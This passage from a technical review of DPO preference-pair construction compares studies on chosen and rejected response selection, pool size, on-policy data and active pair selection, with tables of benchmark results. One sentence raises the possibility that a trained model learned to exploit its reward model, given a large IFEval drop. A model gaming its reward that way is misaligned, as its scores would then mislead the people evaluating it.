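| −1 SD | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| +1 SD | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| +2 SD | 28.4% | – |

In the left-hand column, where the highest-scored response is the chosen one, win rates were similar when the rejected response scored anywhere from the mean down to −2 SD, and lower outside that range. Above the mean, the two responses are too alike, but the drop below −2 SD has a different cause.

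Each figure comes from a single trained model, so small differences are unreliable. Pairing +2 SD with −2 SD scored 48.2% with 200 samples and 50.7% with 400, although doubling the pool hardly changes what those positions mean. A gap of two or three points could therefore be noise, so −2 SD has no clear advantage over −1 SD or the mean. Rejecting the lowest-scored response lowered the result by five to 11 points, which is too large and consistent a drop to dismiss as noise.

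A further test added positions at three and four SD from the mean. With 200 samples and the highest-scored response as chosen, rejecting at −3 SD gave 44.1%, rejecting at −4 SD gave 43.6%, and rejecting the lowest-scored response gave 43.1%. The researchers conclude that going beyond two SD brings no benefit. But under a normal distribution, the lowest of 200 scores reaches −4 SD for fewer than 1% of prompts, so the response closest to −4 SD is almost always the lowest-scored one. The training sets for those two settings would be nearly identical, so the half-point difference between their results is another sign of how much noise to expect.

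No pairing left a model worse than it was before DPO. (One table in the paper lists the untrained Llama at 16.58%, but that figure belongs to the Llama base model after five-sample DPO. The correct one is 23.75%.)

### Best of n against worst of five

Based on these findings, the researchers proposed generating n responses, choosing the highest-scored, and rejecting the lowest-scored of five drawn at random from the n. With n = 5, this is ordinary best-versus-worst pairing. As n grows, the chosen response keeps improving while the rejected one stays about as bad.

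They present the worst of five as a practical substitute for the response at −2 SD, but the two are not close. Under a normal distribution, the worst of five lies on average 1.16 SD below the mean, and it falls below −2 SD for only 11% of prompts. Reaching −2 SD on average would take the worst of about 27. The n/(n + 1) rule for the best of n, which *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) derives without assuming a normal distribution, implies by symmetry that the worst of five sits on average at the 17th percentile, whereas −2 SD is the 2nd percentile of a normal distribution.

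The rule can still work because the worst of five lands between the mean and −2 SD for 86% of prompts, and every position tested in that range did well. It helps by avoiding the extreme bottom of a large pool rather than by hitting a particular point.

With this rule, win rates rose for all four models as n went from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for the instruction-tuned Llama between 100 and 200. With Skywork, another reward model, in place of ArmoRM, win rates rose and then levelled off as n increased.

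The paper also compares its method with the published results of *SimPO*, which used five samples per prompt. All of these figures are for the instruction-tuned Llama:

| Loss and pairs | Samples | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO, best-versus-worst (published) | 5 | 53.7% | 47.5% | 36.5% |
| DPO, best-versus-worst (published) | 5 | 48.2% | 47.5% | 35.2% |
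| DPO, best-versus-worst (new run) | 5 | 45.2% | 47.9% | – |
| SimPO, best-versus-worst (new run) | 400 | 44.6% | 43.9% | 34.8% |
| DPO, best-versus-worst (new run) | 400 | 42.0% | 42.0% | 34.5% |
| DPO, proposed method | 400 | 49.1% | 50.2% | 37.3% |

The AlpacaEval figures in the last row match, to one decimal place, those for pairing the highest-scored response with the one at −2 SD. The row therefore appears to describe that pairing rather than the worst-of-five rule.

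The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. With 80 times as many samples, the proposed method beats the researchers' own five-sample DPO run by 3.9 points but the published one by only 0.9. Published SimPO with five samples is still 4.6 points ahead of the proposed method on the length-controlled win rate, though it trails on the other two measures. Changing the loss therefore improved the length-controlled win rate more than enlarging the pool did, and with far fewer samples. The decline at 400 samples also occurred with the SimPO loss, so the weakness of the lowest-scored response as the rejected response is not specific to DPO.

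To check whether larger pools damaged other abilities, the researchers also tested the instruction-tuned Llama on school science questions (ARC), everyday situations with a choice of continuations (HellaSwag), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and arithmetic word problems (GSM8K).

| Model | ARC | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 57.3 | 58.7 | 36.0 | 75.1 |
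| Proposed rule, n = 5 | 61.4 | 59.2 | 40.6 | 76.9 |
| Proposed rule, n = 200 | 61.4 | 58.8 | 39.7 | 77.3 |

DPO raised all four scores, and pool size made almost no difference. None of these benchmarks measures faithfulness to a source, such as whether a summary is supported by its text. TruthfulQA comes closest, but it tests whether a model's answers about the world are true.

### Why the lowest-scored response makes a poor rejected one

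Best-versus-worst pairing did not produce the best model, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. They recorded the training loss for six pairings, all with the highest-scored response as chosen. The loss hardly fell when the rejected response was at +2 SD, presumably because the model could not distinguish the two responses. It fell further as the score margin widened, and furthest for best-versus-worst.

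An appendix supports this with a calculation. The gap between the highest and lowest of n normally distributed scores is roughly 2√(2 log n) standard deviations, so it widens as the pool grows. The appendix writes the loss in terms of this gap, as −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are the reward-model scores of the chosen and rejected responses. When the gap is wide, the loss is almost flat, so the pair provides little signal and the model fits the peculiarities of extreme responses instead.

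The square-root formula is only an upper bound. It gives a gap of 3.6 SD for five samples and 6.5 for 200, where the exact values are 2.3 and 5.5. The argument still holds on this point, because the exact gap grows faster. Its main problem is that the DPO loss contains log-ratios, not reward-model scores, so every pair starts with the same loss whatever its reward margin. A pair loses its influence only once the model has learned to separate the two responses. With β at 0.01, its weight in the gradient falls to 1% only when the log-ratios differ by about 460.

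"Overfitting" is also a poor description of the training runs. Each model saw each pair only once, so the loss on a new batch was measured on pairs the model had not yet trained on, and memorising earlier pairs would not have lowered it. The low loss means that the model had learned a distinction between best and worst responses that held for new prompts. This distinction was easy to learn but apparently didn't help much on AlpacaEval.

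The 400-sample results allow a more direct test of whether the margin is the cause. Pairing the highest-scored response with the one at −2 SD gave a win rate of 49.1%, while pairing the response at +2 SD with the lowest-scored one gave 39.4%. Under a normal distribution, the responses in both pairs are about 5.0 SD apart, so the difference of almost ten points must come from the responses themselves.

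One possibility is that the lowest-scored responses are outliers. In *BEACON*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a different reward model and found that scores for many individual prompts were roughly normally distributed, but some prompts had mostly high scores and a few very low ones. Suppose that 198 summaries of the library item score around 7 with an SD of 0.5, and two that break off after three words score 0. Best-versus-worst would reject one of the broken summaries. The model rarely writes summaries like these, so learning to avoid them would hardly change its usual output. The −2 SD point for all 200 scores is 5.2, so choosing the response closest to it would reject the weakest of the ordinary summaries, which scores about 5.6.

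This would explain why the bottom of the pool causes trouble and the top does not, but it predicts the wrong result for the extra positions. In the example, −3 SD and −4 SD are 4.4 and 3.5, which are also closer to the weakest ordinary summary than to the broken ones. Rejecting at those positions should therefore have worked as well as rejecting at −2 SD, but it did almost as badly as rejecting the lowest-scored response. Isolated outliers may spoil some prompts, but they cannot account for most of the poor results.

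Another possibility is that the reward model makes mistakes at the extremes. The lowest of 200 scores falls in the bottom 1% of the distribution for 87% of prompts, and a reward model's average accuracy is weak evidence of its accuracy in that 1%. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analysed the opposite case, in which a developer picks the highest-scored of n responses. If a score is the true quality plus normally distributed error, a higher score always indicates a better response on average. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge ones are not very rare, an extreme score mostly reflects a huge error, so the highest-scored response in a very large pool is no better than average.

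Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of responses by score was correct at least as often as the average response. All six exceptions were in code generation. In one of them, the highest-scored of 32 programs was correct 17 points less often than one picked at random. Outside code, the top scores were mostly trustworthy, which fits the finding that the highest-scored response makes a good chosen one.

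The same mathematics applies to the lowest scores with the signs reversed, but Gui and colleagues did not test it there. If the lowest-scored response were often a decent one that the reward model had scored too low, training would push the model away from decent text. Random scoring errors would also make the pairs hard to learn, however, and best-versus-worst pairs were the easiest of all to learn. Any frequent errors would therefore have to be systematic, such as very low scores for some harmless format.

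A further explanation is that larger pools leave out more of the comparisons between responses. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, studied how pool size affects reward model training. As the pool grows, best-versus-worst data shrink towards a single comparison between the very best and the very worst responses. Each comparison becomes clearer, but the data contain less about the responses in between. In a simulation with 131,072 pairs, a reward model trained on pools of two was up to ten points more accurate than one trained on pools of eight. That simulation drew the rejected response independently, but the best-versus-worst version followed the same pattern.

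With real responses to UltraFeedback prompts, Pukdee and colleagues found no such reversal. Larger pools helped when there were few pairs and made little difference when there were many. Training on 2,048 pairs from pools of 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs from pools of two, though the 8,192 pairs took half as many samples to generate. Missing comparisons also don't explain the Llama results, because pairing +2 SD with −2 SD was among the best options even though it too leaves out the middle of the distribution.

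The most plausible explanation is that the lowest-scored responses share conspicuous flaws, which a model quickly learns to recognise and which have little to do with the difference between a good answer and a mediocre one. Reading a few hundred of them would be an easy way to check this. Varying β would also help, since the researchers used only one value per model and 0.01 is well below the usual range. A higher β would keep the trained model closer to the reference model, which might limit the damage.

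### Setting the pool size prompt by prompt

All of these experiments used the same number of samples for every prompt. BEACON, the method that Wan and colleagues propose, decides after each sample whether another is worth its cost. It starts with three responses and estimates the mean m and spread s of the prompt's scores. If z is the best score so far and c is the cost of one more sample, expressed in points of reward, it applies the rule

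```
stop if  h( (z − m) / s ) ≤ c / s
```

The function h gives the cost at which stopping and continuing are equally good, for scores rescaled to a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. It depends on the number of samples already drawn and the maximum allowed, and BEACON looks up its values in a precomputed table. When the scores are all similar, whether good or bad, s is small and c/s is large, so sampling stops early, but it continues when the scores vary widely. To keep rare low outliers from inflating the spread, BEACON replaces any score below its current estimate of the 1st percentile with the mean.

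Wan and colleagues first used the method to pick a single answer from a model without training it. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B reached a win rate of 33.5% with an average of 7.8 samples, compared with 36.0% when picking the best of a fixed 32 samples.

They then used it to build preference pairs for the same model over seven rounds of DPO. In each round, the current model answered the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, and the highest- and lowest-scored answers to each problem formed a pair. One version always drew 16 samples, and the other let BEACON stop after 3 to 16. The two versions had comparable accuracy on a separate set of problems, but BEACON needed fewer samples as the rounds went on and the model's answers became more consistent.

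The two versions differed in how they ranked answers as well as in the number of samples. The fixed version used the reward model's score alone. The BEACON version adjusted each score according to whether the final answer was correct, so a score of 3 became 6 for a correct solution and 1.5 for an incorrect one. This gave BEACON more accurate preference pairs, which could have made up for any loss from its smaller pools.

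The experiment also provides little evidence about the decline with large pools, because the worst of 16 samples is on average only 1.8 SD below the mean. BEACON's stopping rule depends only on the best score, and the rejected response is the worst sample drawn by the time it stops. Developers could use the rule to find the chosen response and take the rejected one from the first five samples, but neither team tried this combination.

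## Whether the chosen or the rejected response matters more

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, changing only the rejected response moved the win rate by up to 20 points. Pan and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that the quality of the chosen response largely decides how well DPO works and the rejected response matters much less. Their experiments support this for the data they used, but many of their responses came from other models, and a model's own samples appear to behave differently.

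### Five quality tiers for each prompt

Pan and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B, after SFT, on 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and separately on 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a collection of volunteer-written conversations. For each prompt they gathered five responses, some from the datasets and some from Mistral models. A 27-billion-parameter reward model sorted the five into tiers: best, high, medium, low and worst. The team then fixed either the chosen or the rejected response and varied the other, with β at 0.1. The results are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, averaged over three runs.

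| Chosen | Rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best | High | 33.6% | 19.6% |

Raising the chosen response from low to best increased the win rate by 10.7 points on UltraFeedback and 5.7 on Open Assistant. Changing the rejected response moved it by only 2.9 and 1.7 points. The tiers are unevenly spaced, but adjusting for this strengthens the result. On UltraFeedback, the chosen response's mean reward rose by 4.0 points between low and best, while the rejected response's varied by 5.3. Each point of reward therefore corresponded to about 2.7 points of win rate for the chosen response and 0.5 for the rejected one.

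In Pan and colleagues' experiments on UltraFeedback, the win rate rose at every step as the rejected response got worse. They report no steady trend for the rejected response, but that is true only of Open Assistant. On both datasets, the lowest-scored of the five responses was the best to reject. This fits the earlier finding that the worst of five samples makes a good rejected response but the worst of 200 does not.

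The chosen response still matters more on other tests, but by a much smaller margin. The next table shows how many points each score moved as one response in the pair varied. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

| Benchmark | UltraFeedback: chosen varies | UltraFeedback: rejected varies | Open Assistant: chosen varies | Open Assistant: rejected varies |
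|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 10.7 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 6.1 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| MMLU | 3.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| IFEval | 1.6 | 1.4 | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| GSM8K | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, the chosen and rejected responses mattered equally, though changes this small may be noise. On UltraFeedback, the medium tier of chosen responses gave lower IFEval and GSM8K scores than the low tier, although Pan and colleagues write that scores on every benchmark rose with chosen quality. All seven models trained on Open Assistant data also scored lower on IFEval (66.5 to 72.7) than the model did before DPO (74.3).

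### Chosen quality against reward margin

When the rejected response stays at the worst tier, a better chosen response also widens the reward margin. To separate the two effects, Pan and colleagues built six more training sets from UltraFeedback:

| Mean score of chosen | Mean margin | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
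| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

Better chosen responses raised the win rate by 8.7 points (from 24.3% to 33.0%) when the margin was about 3.5, and by 7.1 points (from 21.3% to 28.4%) when it was about 1.4. The rejected responses also had to improve in these comparisons to keep the margin constant. When the chosen responses were identical, a wider margin added only 1.4 points in one case and 0.8 in the other. Throughout the table, a lower chosen score goes with a lower win rate, whatever the margin.

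Pan and colleagues also report a larger effect of the margin, 3.0 to 4.6 points, from sets in which they describe the quality of the chosen responses as constant. But the chosen scores in those sets differed by 0.6 and 1.4 points of reward, so some of that effect comes from differences in the chosen responses.

### Gains from weak chosen responses

Pan and colleagues infer from their formula for the ideal DPO model that training is unlikely to produce responses much better than the chosen ones. The formula supports this only in the special case described earlier, in which the ideal model reproduces the chosen responses. At the usual, lower values of β, training can make a model's responses much better than the chosen ones.

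*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) used bold section headings to show that DPO can push a model in the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, well past the chosen response itself. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct normally averaged 5.9 headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO with three-heading responses as chosen and two-heading responses as rejected raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses lowered the average to 1.1, and when both had three headings it barely changed, at 6.1.

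They then tested the idea on general quality, starting from the same Tulu 3 8B model that Pan and colleagues used. A small model wrote all the chosen responses, an even smaller one from the same family wrote the rejected ones, and no judge scored the pairs. The last row shows the original Tulu 3 data, for which GPT-4o scored responses from much stronger models.

| Chosen over rejected | AlpacaEval score of the chosen responses' writer | Tulu after DPO: AlpacaEval | Tulu after DPO: average of 11 benchmarks |
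|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 12.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 7.2 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 18.7 | 24.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 17.8 | 36.1 | 63.4 |
| Tulu 3 preference data | – | 32.8 | 63.0 |

Tulu reached 36.1 on AlpacaEval when trained with chosen responses from a model that scores 17.8, so it was not limited to the level of its chosen responses. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback all responses from models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. SFT on the remaining chosen responses cut Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's AlpacaEval score from 24.9 to 8.9, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 26.3.

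The quality of the chosen response still mattered up to a point. Geng and colleagues trained Tulu on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Chosen responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is much weaker than Tulu, gave smaller gains than those from larger models. Once the chosen responses were about as good as Tulu's own, further improvements made little difference. The quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses also stopped mattering beyond about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Pairing responses from the 72-billion-parameter model with those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made Tulu worse. The researchers suspect this happened because both responses were so much better than Tulu's own that lowering the probability of either did harm.

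The two teams' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response had its largest effect on AlpacaEval and modest effects on benchmarks that test knowledge, reasoning or code. Geng and colleagues describe a levelling-off in an average of 11 benchmarks, most of which are of the latter kind. Both teams found that once the margin is large enough, widening it further helps little.

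One experiment by Geng and colleagues comes close to using a model's own samples. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated the chosen responses by greedy decoding, and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family generated the rejected ones. DPO raised the 8B model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on the same chosen responses lowered it to 62.7, and DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain from DPO is small, but it can only have come from the contrast with the rejected responses, since the model could already generate every chosen response.

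### When DPO reduces to fine-tuning on the chosen responses

Pan and colleagues prove that one form of DPO is almost the same as SFT. In this form the chosen responses stay fixed, and the current model writes new rejected responses throughout training. When the rejected response is a random draw from the model, the part of the DPO gradient that lowers it averages to zero:

```
average of ∇log π(y|x) = Σ π(y|x) · ∇log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0
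```

The sum runs over all possible responses, whose probabilities always add up to one. Lowering the probability of random samples from the model's own output therefore pushes the model in no particular direction on average. This leaves the SFT gradient for the chosen responses, multiplied by β/2, where 1/2 is the starting value of the weight σ in the DPO gradient. A smaller correction term acts as a penalty for drifting away from the reference model.

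On the first training step the result is exact, because every log-ratio is still zero. Later the weight depends on which rejected response the model sampled, so the cancellation is only approximate. With β = 0.1, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.27 when the chosen response's log-ratio exceeds the rejected response's by 10.

The proof does not cover best-versus-worst selection. The lowest-scored of several samples is not a random draw, so its gradient does not average to zero. The first update is the SFT gradient on the best samples minus the SFT gradient on the worst. A response at the 90th percentile has the same weight among the chosen responses as one at the 10th percentile has among the rejected, so that update does not favour the chosen side.

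Pan and colleagues tested the prediction using the best tier as the chosen responses. The results below are for UltraFeedback. The last row repeats the earlier best-versus-worst result, which uses the same chosen responses.

| Training | AlpacaEval | TruthfulQA | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the chosen responses | 35.8 | 57.1 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, rejected from the current model | 37.6 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 79.7 |
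| DPO, rejected from the worst tier | 36.5 | 62.2 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 80.4 |

The first two rows are close, as the theorem predicts, and on Open Assistant the AlpacaEval scores were 18.7 for SFT and 19.0 for DPO. Together with the proof, these similar scores are good evidence that the two methods changed the model in the same way, though the scores alone do not prove it.

The third row weakens the broader claim that rejected responses matter little. Using worst-tier responses as the rejected ones, instead of the current model's, barely affected AlpacaEval but raised TruthfulQA by 4.2 points, IFEval by 2.9 and MMLU by 2.8. On those three benchmarks, changing the rejected responses made more difference than switching between SFT and DPO with on-policy rejected responses.

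### Responses that never appear in the data

Pan and colleagues prove that DPO gives no training signal for responses absent from the data, and they argue from this that the data must contain high-quality responses. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove the same theorem in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*.

Both proofs ignore the weights that responses share in a neural network. With shared weights, a training step on one pair changes the log-probability of some other response z, to a first approximation, by

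```
η · β · σ( β · (h_l − h_w) ) · ∇log π(z|x) · ( ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) )
```

where η is the step size and the product of the two gradients is a dot product. The change is zero only if the gradient for z has no net overlap with the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses. The theorem in effect assumes that different responses never overlap. Taken literally, it would also mean that DPO cannot improve a model's answers to new prompts, since none of them appear in the data. Yet Tulu's AlpacaEval score almost tripled after training on other prompts.

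Kim and colleagues tested the theorem by training a model for one step on a single pair. The chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. Most other responses hardly changed, but one similar in meaning to the chosen response also became noticeably more likely. When they trained for a step on the whole dataset, many of the chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this to interference between similar responses.

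Overlap between the chosen and rejected responses can also make a wrong response more likely. In the single-token experiments of *Unintentional Unalignment*, training a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. The update follows the difference between the model's internal vectors for the two words. What the vectors have in common largely cancels out, and the remainder can point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

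The same effect can appear with full-length responses. Training Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate on one benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop. A quality score therefore doesn't capture everything that matters about a rejected response, because a pair can also do harm if the rejected response is too similar to the chosen one.

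Coverage still matters in practice, though less than the theorem implies, because training on a good response raises its probability more reliably than relying on a favourable overlap with other training responses.

### Why the rejected response matters more in a model's own samples

The two sets of experiments gave very different results for how much the rejected response matters. *Finding the Sweet Spot* found a 20-point effect, and the win rate still varied by seven points among rejected responses at the mean or below. In Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback test, the full range was 2.9 points.

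Differences in set-up could explain some of this. Pan and colleagues used another model and a β ten times as high, and they averaged three runs while the other team had one. They also had no rejected response as extreme as the lowest of 400. But these differences don't easily explain the contrast at the top of the pool. Pairing the best of five responses with the second-best gave Pan and colleagues nearly their full gain, while pairing the highest of 400 with the response at +2 SD gave the other team by far the worst result for that chosen response. If scores are normally distributed, the best and second-best of five are on average closer together (0.67 SD) than the highest of 400 and the response at +2 SD (0.97 SD).

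The source of the chosen responses is a more likely explanation. Pan and colleagues' best tier was much better than Tulu's own responses, and SFT on that tier alone raised the win rate from 12.7% to 35.8%. When the chosen responses are this much better, DPO can succeed by teaching the model to imitate them, and almost any rejected response works. A model's own best samples give it much less to imitate, so more of the learning has to come from the contrast between the two responses. Nobody has tested this directly by training one model on the same tiers with both on-policy and off-policy responses.

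Kim and colleagues changed the chosen responses in UltraFeedback while keeping the rejected ones the same. They had Tulu 3 8B write 16 responses to each prompt and used a reward model to score them. If the highest-scoring response beat the existing chosen response, they used it instead. The resulting model beat one trained on the original pairs on 52.7% of prompts, according to the same reward model. It scored lower on TruthfulQA (55.2 against 58.9) and MMLU (62.9 against 64.0).

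After a second round with samples from the new model, the figure rose to 58.6%, but IFEval fell from 76.2 to 68.6. Kim and colleagues see no sign that the model had learned to exploit the reward model, but such a large drop on IFEval is a reason to doubt that conclusion. They do not report how much the replacements raised the scores of the chosen responses, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of how much a model can gain from better chosen responses drawn from its own samples.

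### When a model's own samples are too poor

Weak models may not write anything good enough to serve as a chosen response. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of pairs built on the same UltraFeedback prompts. The on-policy pairs contained two samples from the model being trained, and the off-policy pairs contained other models' responses, which come with the dataset. PairRM marked the better response in every pair. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval after one round of DPO. The last column is the share of comparisons, made before training, in which PairRM preferred the model's own response to an off-policy one.

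| Model | Before DPO | Off-policy pairs | On-policy pairs | Own response preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 62% |
| Zephyr 7B (SFT) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% | 35% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 23% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 22% |

Llama gained three times as much from its own responses as from off-policy ones, while Zephyr gained less than half as much. The three weakest models ended slightly below their starting point after training on their own responses. Those differences are small, though, and a win rate of about 5% on AlpacaEval has a standard error of up to 0.8 points.

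The better choice can change during training. After a first round on off-policy pairs, Zephyr rose to 33.3% with a second round on its own responses, but only to 23.8% with a second round on more off-policy pairs. When both rounds used its own responses, it reached only 19.2%.

Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model has learned little about the judge's preferences and needs diverse pairs. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it already writes reasonable answers and needs high-quality pairs. To test this explanation separately from whether the data is on-policy, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama 3 8B Instruct. These pairs are off-policy for Zephyr, but the two responses in each are similar. The responses are also high in quality, with a length-controlled win rate of 58.8% against the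 chosen UltraFeedback responses when judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

Starting from the SFT model, Zephyr reached only 13.5% with the Llama pairs, about the same as with its own pairs. After a round on UltraFeedback pairs, the Llama pairs brought it to 29.3%, well above the result of a second round on UltraFeedback. The better responses gave the worse result in the first round, so quality alone did not decide the outcome. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the quality of the chosen response matters most.

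Sun and colleagues measured diversity as the difference in log-probability between the two responses in a pair, which reflects the contrast within pairs more than variety across the dataset. The weaker model may therefore have needed this contrast rather than diversity, which would agree with Geng and colleagues' finding that pairs need a minimum difference in quality.

Sun and colleagues propose using the comparison in the table's last column to decide which data to train on. Their rule is to use the model's own responses if the judge prefers them more than half the time, and the off-policy pairs otherwise. (The caption to their results defines the score the other way round, but only this reading fits their algorithm and conclusions.) The check uses 2,000 prompts and takes about 3% as much compute as one pass of DPO training. It was right for all five untrained models, although Pythia got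 worse with either kind of data. It was wrong for Zephyr after an on-policy round, when the score was 58% but off-policy pairs still worked better.

The score depends on the model, the alternative data and the judge, so the same model could be in either stage. The on-policy pairs came from only two samples per prompt, so a larger pool might have made Zephyr's own samples more useful.

Another option is to mix the two kinds of data. Pan and colleagues replaced 10% or 20% of their UltraFeedback pairs with partly on-policy ones. For each of these prompts, they sampled eight responses from Tulu at temperature 0.6 and kept the one with the highest reward model score. If it scored higher than the existing chosen response, it became the new chosen response and the old one became the rejected response. Otherwise, the sampled response became the rejected response.

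| Off-policy data | No on-policy pairs | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-tier chosen responses | 34.5% | 39.4% | 39.2% |
| Lower-quality chosen responses | 25.8% | 27.7% | 27.4% |

With good off-policy data, changing a tenth of the pairs added 4.9 points, more than Pan and colleagues gained by changing the rejected response in every pair. GSM8K also rose, from 80.8 to 82.2, but TruthfulQA fell from 58.6 to 56.7. Every altered pair lost its original rejected response, while its chosen response either stayed the same or improved. The researchers do not report how often Tulu's response became the chosen one, so the gain could have come from changes to either the chosen or the rejected responses.

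The gain was smaller with weaker off-policy data, and Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy samples add to good data but cannot make up for poor data. The difference between the gains may be larger than the table shows, because the 25.8% baseline comes from the run with low-tier chosen responses, while the mixed sets appear to use the medium tier, which scored 26.7% without on-policy pairs. The gain from 10% on-policy pairs would then be 1.0 point instead of 1.9. Pan and colleagues stopped at 20% because they expected larger shares to make training unstable, although recipes like the one in *SimPO* train entirely on the model's own responses.

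## Random pairs against pairs selected as most informative

When labels are expensive, pairs can be selected first so that a judge labels only those. The simplest method is random selection. Active selection instead picks the pairs predicted to teach the model most, with the aim of needing fewer labels. Oh and colleagues compared the two while the model kept generating new candidates, and found no consistent advantage for active selection. Other work from 2026 reports gains from more deliberate selection, though under different conditions.

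### How the active rule picks pairs

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, proposed the rule that Oh and colleagues tested. It begins by looking for prompts on which the model is uncertain. The model generates M responses y_1, …, y_M to each prompt x, and the rule estimates the entropy of its output as

```
H(x) ≈ −(1/M) · Σ log π(y_m|x)
```

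The entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many different responses, and the rule keeps the prompts with the highest entropy. Longer responses also tend to raise the entropy, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. A 200-token answer averaging −0.1 per token has a log-probability of −20, while a 10-token answer averaging −0.5 has one of −5. The rule therefore favours prompts that call for long answers, even if each token is easy to predict.

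From the remaining prompts, the rule takes the pairs with the largest implicit reward margin:

```
margin = β · | h(y_1) − h(y_2) |
```

Here h(y) is the log-ratio from the DPO loss, and DPO treats β · h(y) as the model's own reward for the response. Suppose β is 0.1 and four summaries of the library item have log-ratios of +12, +3, −1 and −8. The rule pairs the summaries at +12 and −8, which have a margin of 0.1 × 20 = 2, and a judge then marks one of them as chosen.

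Best-versus-worst also pairs the two ends of a ranking, but its ranking comes from an external score, which determines which response is chosen and which is rejected. The implicit reward reflects only how training has changed the model so far, and the judge can reverse its order. Muldrew and colleagues hope for such reversals. In the example, the pair's weight in the DPO gradient is 0.88 if the judge prefers the summary at −8 and 0.12 if it prefers the one at +12, so confident mistakes lead to large corrections.

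The argument depends on the model being wrong on more than half of the pairs with a large margin, since otherwise a large margin doesn't raise their average weight. For example, if the judge agrees with the model on 70% of pairs with a margin of 2, their average weight is 0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.88 = 0.35, below the 0.5 of a pair with no margin. At the start of training, the model equals the reference model, so every margin is zero and the rule can't rank the pairs.

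Muldrew and colleagues nevertheless measured gains on two models with about 0.8 billion parameters. They generated two responses per prompt and used GPT-4 both to label the pairs and to grade the results. When the task was to continue film reviews positively, selecting pairs by margin alone gave a win rate of 82% with 256 labels, against 76% for random pairs. With 768 labels, the rates were 90% and 88%. On Reddit summaries, they were 60% and 56% with 512 labels. These are averages over nine runs, with standard errors of about one percentage point or less. With only 128 labels, the two methods did about equally well, as expected when the margins start at zero.

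### Random and active selection in online training

Oh and colleagues used the newer models Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained on three tasks with 10,000 examples each. The harmlessness and helpfulness examples came from Anthropic's data, and the general instructions came from UltraFeedback. After SFT, they trained each model with online DPO for 625 steps. Random selection drew pairs uniformly from the current candidate pools, while active selection chose them by entropy and then by margin.

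The judges were a small, older reward model based on DeBERTa; Skywork, a stronger reward model with 8 billion parameters; Beaver, a 7-billion-parameter reward model for safety; and three sizes of GPT-5. The win rates below compare each trained model with its SFT starting point, as judged by the model that labelled its training pairs.

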